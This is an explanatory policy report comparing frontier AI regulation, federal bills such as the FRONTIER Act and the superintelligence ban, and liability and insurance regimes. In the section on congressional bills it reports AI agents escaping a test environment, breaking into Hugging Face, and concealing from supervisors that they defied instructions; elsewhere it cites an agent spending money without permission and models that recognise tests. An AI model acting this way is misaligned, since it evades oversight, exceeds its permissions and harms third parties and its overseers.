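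The auditor must give the company a signed report that describes any failings and anything it could not examine, and keep its evidence for ten years. The auditor cannot punish its own employees for reporting misconduct to the state. After giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. AI auditors therefore enter the system by registering, but the state can remove them as it could if they were licensed. California will have more power to stop an auditor from operating than to stop the developer it audits. Accountants can mostly follow their profession's existing rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

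California provides for the recognition of verifiers who can audit AI developers, but does not require developers to use them. Illinois does require audits, and a developer that needs one may well choose a verifier that California has recognised. However, Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, and California's deadline for finishing its criteria is the same month, so California may not have recognised any verifiers by then.

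### The rules compared

| Rules | Who is covered | Duty before release | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and obtain a filing number | CAC tests | Set mostly by other laws | Yes, by withholding the filing or suspending the service |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; stricter duties usually above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Outside evaluators under the code; Commission inspections | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing it |
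| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | None required | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE (from 2027) | Same as California | Same, plus registration | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
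| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and verifiers | None for developers | Voluntary | Loss of recognition or registration, with referral to prosecutors | No |

The American penalties are small relative to company revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for that second company is 600 times as high. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but a developer that expected to earn $50 million from releasing a model a week early would not delay the release to avoid a $1 million penalty. These laws depend more on a company's fear of bad publicity and on the chance that a broken promise would help the other side in a lawsuit.

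The state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress is considering whether to override them.

### Compliance and alleged breaches

China has the longest record of enforcement. In 2024 officials in Chongqing acted against a company that had offered the public access to ChatGPT without a security assessment. In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, the CAC reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. Some had skipped the filing, while others offered services such as removing people's clothes from photographs. The total suggests that many small operators either didn't know about the rules or expected to escape notice, even though China controls its internet closely. The total doesn't show how often large developers broke the rules.

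In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The code is voluntary, but Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published plan when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the plan therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the plan's wording was ambiguous, and that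 it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

No public penalty appears to have followed. The dispute was about what a sentence in the company's own document meant, and the company was the first to interpret it. In California, only the attorney general can take such a case to court. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois, paid by the company, would have to judge a similar question every year.

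## Bills before the US Congress: from outside audits to federal permits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand agents escaped, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes other break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, also during tests. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills. All these break-ins happened during tests, so a law that controlled only the release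 of models would not have prevented them.

### Voluntary promises and informal pressure

The mildest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. According to press reports, it commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not require them to get permission for anything. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

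Some companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that promise on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started giving researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. A resident examiner can see a model while the company is still deciding what to do with it, whereas an annual auditor may arrive after the release. But unlike the NRC's resident inspectors, who work for an agency that can close the plant, METR's researchers have no such power behind them, and Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

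Officials can already delay or shut down a model without a new law. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House says it will keep the details secret. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process has no published criteria, and that developers probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. In the same period, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

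A developer in this position may need permission in practice but cannot look up the standard it has to meet. De Mooy accepts that officials should review powerful models for security. She wants them to publish the threshold that triggers a review, as they once published the key lengths that made encryption software subject to export controls.

### Audits and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). His co-author is Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published on 4 June.

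The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would base a developer's duties on its size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by its release and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation.

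The $50 million test works out at less than $17 million a year, far below the $500 million a year in the state laws, so the bill would reach well-funded start-ups that those laws mostly spare. A developer with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials would have no power to extend the rules to those models.

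The annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its own plan, as in Illinois. The verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough, a review that no American state requires. It would also weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Few regulators would license a power station on those terms. The people harmed by the disaster also may not be the ones who receive the benefits.

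At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to reply in writing, and the verifier another week to say whether the reply was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so within a week. These rules would also apply to models that a company used only internally.

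However, the bill does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems a verifier finds. It penalizes developers for failing to hire the verifier, give it access or respond to it. The department's regulations might also require developers to act on the verifier's findings.

The bill improves on the states' incident rules in one important way, by requiring developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody has been hurt. New York and California generally require reports only after an injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under the bill if the agents ran on a model above the threshold. Breaking the disclosure or reporting rules could cost up to $1 million for each day of each violation, so a developer that hid a theft for a month could owe about $30 million.

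### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

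Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would have a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary served a provisional order. If the order was served on 1 March, the developer could apply for a hearing until 11 March, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April, but the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, until mid-July. The Secretary would need new findings for each renewal.

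The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but the disaster itself may still be some way off. The Secretary could argue that a model that might help someone make a weapon next year already poses such a risk. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. This limit could be a serious weakness if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required film censors to get a prompt court ruling. 45 days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

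The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should reduce the informal pressure De Mooy describes, although officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find defiance profitable if money were the only penalty. But wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

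An order would normally extend to retrained versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with the developer, but not others who had already downloaded the weights. A developer might want to obey but be unable to shut its model down, so Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to do so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI caused certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow an order earlier.

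The Commerce Department may be the wrong place for this power. It promotes American business and also regulates some of it, so its Secretary could face much the same conflict as the old Atomic Energy Commission did.

### The dispute over state laws

In return for these federal duties, states could no longer make AI developers publish safety plans, submit to outside audits or report incidents in order to prevent catastrophes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws to developers. Their attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development more generally, according to the LessWrong post *Congress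 moves at tech pace*.

The override would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans and hire auditors. For most of that year, there might be no American law requiring developers to have a safety plan. A state could argue that the override applies only to "new substantive obligations" and not to laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary suggests they meant to override existing laws too. Congress could easily close the gap by delaying the override until the federal duties start.

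Supporters of a national law want to spare companies from following several sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the modest state laws already resemble one another and suggests they could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that replaces them. This similarity also weakens the complaint about cost, since a company can meet similar duties in three states with much the same paperwork. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that states should keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong law.

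In November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and submit that work to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum would let California try stricter rules, but developers would lose the uniformity that gives them a reason to support the bill.

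### Ideas from courts, laboratories and banks

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, with registered outside evaluators, 72-hour alerts and the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Stopping a dangerous model would require a court order rather than a cabinet secretary's decision. A judge is less likely than a politician to punish a company for its views or spare it because of its donations. American courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the extra step need not take long, but a judge with no technical staff would depend heavily on the evaluators. Stigler's work also gives reason to suspect that a company will draft rules that suit it better than its rivals.

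The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an outline from November 2026, borrows from nuclear safety, biological laboratories and banking. The US Department of Energy sorts its own nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could spread, from only people close to the material in the lowest category to people beyond the site in the highest. Biosafety levels work similarly. A regulator could likewise set stricter rules for an AI model that can help make weapons than for one that only writes advertisements. Such rules would match the danger more closely than a compute threshold does.

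Models are hard to categorise because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes months later. Nuclear officials, by contrast, can weigh the plutonium in a building before they decide how to guard it, and a biologist usually knows which virus is in the flask. The cautious solution is to place each new model in the highest category until tests justify a lower one. That would be expensive, and as with product approval, a model that recognised the tests could be placed in too low a category.

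Resident bank examiners are one model for overseeing AI developers. These federal examiners work full-time at the largest American banks, where they can read confidential records and press managers to correct problems before customers notice them. They have legal backing, which METR lacks at Anthropic. The model's weakness is that examiners did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, even though they were already working at large banks.

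### Federal approval before training and release

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

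According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is the EU's threshold and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the pause would affect many companies besides the leading developers. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Its length is hard to predict because a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or Congress could do so by refusing to fund them.

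After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter would be a full licence, since the department could refuse it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. The sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which means forcing a company to dissolve.

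The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a milder draft, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or released certain AI systems, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping a model for its own research. It would also ban the most dangerous systems outright. Under S. 2938, by contrast, a developer could release a model that had failed every test, which would make compulsory testing much less useful.

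### Prison for people who build AI

These bills would punish individuals for different degrees of fault. Under the FRONTIER Act, only someone who wilfully defied an emergency order could go to prison. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, certain company decision-makers, and individuals who don't work for a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for violating the law recklessly, which usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would also cover lower-ranking employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

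The case for personal penalties is that even a large fine mostly falls on shareholders, while executives who hurried a release may keep their bonuses. The threat of punishment could also help employees refuse a dangerous instruction, as Sharma hopes a professional licence would. But staff who fear prison may stop writing down their doubts or reporting mistakes. American aviation regulators address this by offering pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report an unintentional error. An AI law could do the same for engineers.

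Prison is much easier to justify for defying a written order than for misjudging the abilities of a model that has not yet been trained, because an executive who receives an order knows exactly what it forbids. A ban on working in the industry, which English printers faced under the 1662 Act, would be a reasonable punishment for less serious offences.

### One model under each proposal

A hypothetical company has $8 billion in revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it for three months to write code for its successor, and then prepares to sell access to it. During the second month of internal use, an outside evaluator finds that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

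| Proposal | Who must agree before training | Before internal use | Before release | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Not covered by the testing rule | Independent testing required | Independent testing required | Banned outright if among the most dangerous systems |
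| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | The new department | No separate approval reported, but the company needs a charter | The new department | The new department |

Under the White House accord, the evaluator could warn the company's board, but the board would not have to act. The evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would be a licensed verifier, required to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it judged the risk imminent. The Secretary could then halt both the internal work and the release. For a risk it judged serious but not imminent, the verifier could only recommend changes.

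Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the company could not train this model at all during the pause. After the pause, the ability to help design biological weapons would be one of the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the bill forbids. The company might not discover this ability until after training, so the department would presumably have to let it remove the ability and try again, or few companies would risk a large training run.

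### Definitions, foreign rivals and paid verifiers

Many of these proposals depend on terms that are hard to define. Lorica, who is usually cautious about new regulation, asks whether a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training process is engaged in recursive self-improvement. The forbidden characteristics in the Sanders and Casar bill also include the capacity to deceive humans, which might cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie.

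The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say the best models of 2026 already do. The later definition requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains.

A department could clarify such terms in regulations, as the NRC did for reactors. The need for precision also depends on the penalty. A company unsure whether its work counts as recursive self-improvement can disclose it anyway under Trahan's revision, with little burden, but an engineer facing 20 years in prison needs to know exactly what the law prohibits. In 1695 the House of Commons complained that the law banned "offensive" books without defining them. That objection applies much more strongly to the superintelligence bill than to the FRONTIER Act.

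Foreign competition is also a much better argument against a pause than against audits. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning against China. If the best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, and many of them are Chinese, a year-long American pause could give China the lead. An audit or a 72-hour report would hardly slow a developer. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect even without such agreements. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry decides for itself how much risk to take.

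Supporters could also argue that being ahead helps little if the leading developer cannot control its own models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorse the superintelligence bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group. Their support shows that some well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not that a unilateral pause would reduce it.

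The FRONTIER Act's main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Lorica compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that banks paid before 2008 and that gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. As a partial safeguard, the bill would require verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the industry to get a licence. They could lose that licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. The Government Accountability Office would report on verifiers' independence every year.

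But the bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Immunity would make it easier to attract verifiers to a new and risky business, while removing one of their main reasons to be careful. The department could compensate by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, the method that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

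### The Congress of 2027

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the new Congress meets in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a presidential veto if every member voted.

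With these numbers, a bill has a better chance if it has Republican support. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, but Trahan was considering going ahead with her revision without Obernolte. That might please Democrats who want to protect state laws, but the bill would probably need Trump's signature, and he opposes sweeping federal controls. Congress could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which it nearly always passes. It overrode Trump's veto of one such bill in January 2021.

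Public concern may help. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But that 56% includes people who were mainly worried about a data centre near their home, so it is weak evidence of support for licensing developers. The new House will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations.

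Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, which could lead to more state AI laws. Developers would then have a stronger reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for an override of state laws. Trahan's revision would make that trade less attractive, because a developer that accepted a demanding federal audit could still face a tougher one in California.

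## Liability and insurance for AI developers

A government can make AI developers pay for any harm their models cause instead of deciding in advance which models are safe enough. As Shavell showed, this works badly when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. But many accidents with AI agents are small enough for developers to pay for. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that reportedly spent someone's money without permission. Liability also needs no new agency because it uses existing courts.

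### Who pays for a break-in

Suppose a travel agency rents an AI agent and tells it to find cheap hotel rooms. The agent breaks into a booking company's computers to read unpublished prices, and damages the database. Repairs and lost business cost the booking company $5 million. The company has no contract with the agency or with the agent's developer.

According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), American law treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. California's AB 316 expressly rules out that defence. Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* notes that defendants there can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the AI did not cause the injury.

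Hacking laws may not help the booking company. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if the defendant meant to access a computer without permission, and neither the agency nor the developer meant to.

To win a negligence case, the booking company must show that carelessness by the agency or the developer caused its loss. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a developer would struggle to argue that such a break-in was unforeseeable, but there is no settled standard for the precautions developers should take. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the company might recover nothing for a week of lost bookings.

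Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even to people who never bought one. The booking company would usually have to show that a safer design was available, perhaps one that stopped the agent from using passwords nobody had given it. Courts have often doubted that software is a product, but the judge in the Character.AI case let product liability claims go ahead. Another difficulty, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, is that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful as it takes in new data.

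Under strict liability, the booking company would not have to prove carelessness. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for any injuries that result, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the best-known advocate of using lawsuits to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, would apply the same rule to frontier AI. Courts normally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Using an AI agent is common but training a frontier model is not, so the result could depend on which activity a judge considers.

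Developers can also pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The booking company never agreed to those terms and can still sue the developer, but the travel agency may ultimately have to pay. That would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent break-ins, even though it knows far more about preventing them than a travel agency does.

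### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

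Let U be the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, and q the probability that the same danger leads to an accident small enough for a court to deal with. The punitive damages for that accident should be

D = U / q

Suppose releasing the travel agency's agent carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing 100 trillion dollars. U is then 1 billion dollars. If only one in twenty such releases leads to an accident like the break-in, the damages must be twenty times U, or 20 billion dollars. The developer's expected cost is then 1 billion dollars, which equals the risk it imposes on everyone else.

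Punitive damages would make the developer willing to spend far more on safety. If it had to pay only the booking company's 5 million dollars, a precaution that halved both risks would save it an average of 125,000 dollars. With punitive damages, the same precaution would save it an average of about 500 million dollars.

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million instead, the damages would fall from 20 billion dollars to 200 million. Each side would hire experts to defend its preferred number, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Safety regulators can often require a sensible precaution without quantifying the risk.

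Existing American law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An award of 20 billion dollars is 4,000 times the booking company's loss. The Court had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil's damages are for a risk to nearly everyone, so they would probably need a new statute, and courts might still find them unconstitutional.

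Proving who caused the harm can also be difficult. The booking company may never learn whose agent broke in. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon, the developer will blame the terrorist and may argue that he could have found the same information in a library.

Large damages could also lead developers to prevent the wrong accidents. A developer might find a cheap way to stop small break-ins that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. In the example, this would save the developer about 1 billion dollars in expected damages but everyone else only 250,000 dollars. Weil conceded the problem in a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His answer is to make the damages depend heavily on how much preventing that type of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is the right principle, but the court would have to estimate another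 quantity to apply it. A developer would also pay nothing under the scheme if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

### Insurers as private licensors

A developer with $10 billion could not pay $20 billion in damages. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice for his talk at Harvard College (2026).

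If the law requires developers to have insurance to operate, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer has much the same effect as a regulator's refusal to license it. The insurer can test the model, require that agents work without access to the open internet, charge careless developers more, and cancel the policy if they break its conditions. Unlike a verifier that a developer pays for a report, the insurer loses its own money if it is too lenient. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since 1866, and boilers exploded often enough for its engineers to learn why.

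Insurers of frontier AI would have much less experience to learn from, and their losses could arrive all at once. A car insurer covering a million drivers, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim in a year, expects to pay $100 million, and in almost every year it will pay between $97 million and $103 million. If a thousand businesses all use the same AI agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw costs every one of them $10 million, their insurer's expected loss is also $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. It must keep that money available or buy cover from other insurers, and either is expensive.

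An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit, much as a company has none to care about harm beyond what its assets could cover. The insurer will insist on precautions against ordinary claims but has little reason to pay for research into the worst losses. Under nuclear licensing, the government addresses this by setting safety rules as well as requiring insurance.

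Relying on private insurers to refuse coverage also has drawbacks. An insurer can turn away a safe start-up just for lack of data, and the start-up has no right of appeal. A reckless developer can still get coverage if a single insurer agrees to provide it.

### What insurers have done

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused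 thousands of losses at once.

AI developers have little insurance for their size. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims.

Some specialist firms, by contrast, have begun insuring AI risks. Since 2025 Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Of these firms, it most resembles a private licensor, but no law requires anyone to buy its policies. These products are designed to cover commercial losses, such as those from a chatbot's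 mistake, and offer little protection against a catastrophe.

### The liability bills

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Even the last ground, for which the bill's term is strict liability, is narrower than Weil's version because it depends on the condition of the product.

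Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Companies are not on that list, so the booking company might have to persuade an attorney general to act. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which could compensate earlier victims but cannot deter past conduct. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that states could go further if their laws fit the bill's aims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

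Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in a draft law in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would cover financial harm, which negligence law often leaves out. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, making it harder for a developer to shift the losses to the travel agency.

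In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals directly with break-ins. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A business that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. The booking company would have a much stronger case against the developer because it would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

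Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. Criminal charges would also depend on whether precautions were reasonable, and prison is a harsh penalty while nobody has defined which precautions are reasonable.

Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Crowell & Moring says both October proposals would create new grounds for lawsuits over hacking.

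A New Jersey bill, A5607, is stricter about fault but protects fewer people. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that a chatbot provider would have to pay for any injury to a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill would not help the booking company, which was not a user. Neither house had passed the bill when the article appeared.

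### The European Union's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims who could not see how an AI system worked. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

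The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer remains responsible for defects caused by later updates or learning under its control.

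Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use for work, so the booking company would get nothing. A customer might recover the cost of restoring private files that the agent destroyed, but not the price of a missed holiday. Developers can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose developers often discover new abilities after release.

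### Whether licensing must come first

An essay published by Common Dreams in October 2026 argues that liability cannot be the main safeguard. Shareholders can lose no more than they invest, and the essay regards this limit as a privilege the state grants on the understanding that someone will insure, regulate or compensate the harm a company does. Insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills most of them. The essay therefore calls for independent tests and a licence before developers sell shares to the public.

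The argument is right about compensation but less complete about deterrence. Weil's damages would be owed after a near miss, while the company and its victims still existed. A court can also act before any catastrophe. Dickinson Wright describes a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If he won, the court would impose something close to a licence on OpenAI but not on its competitors.

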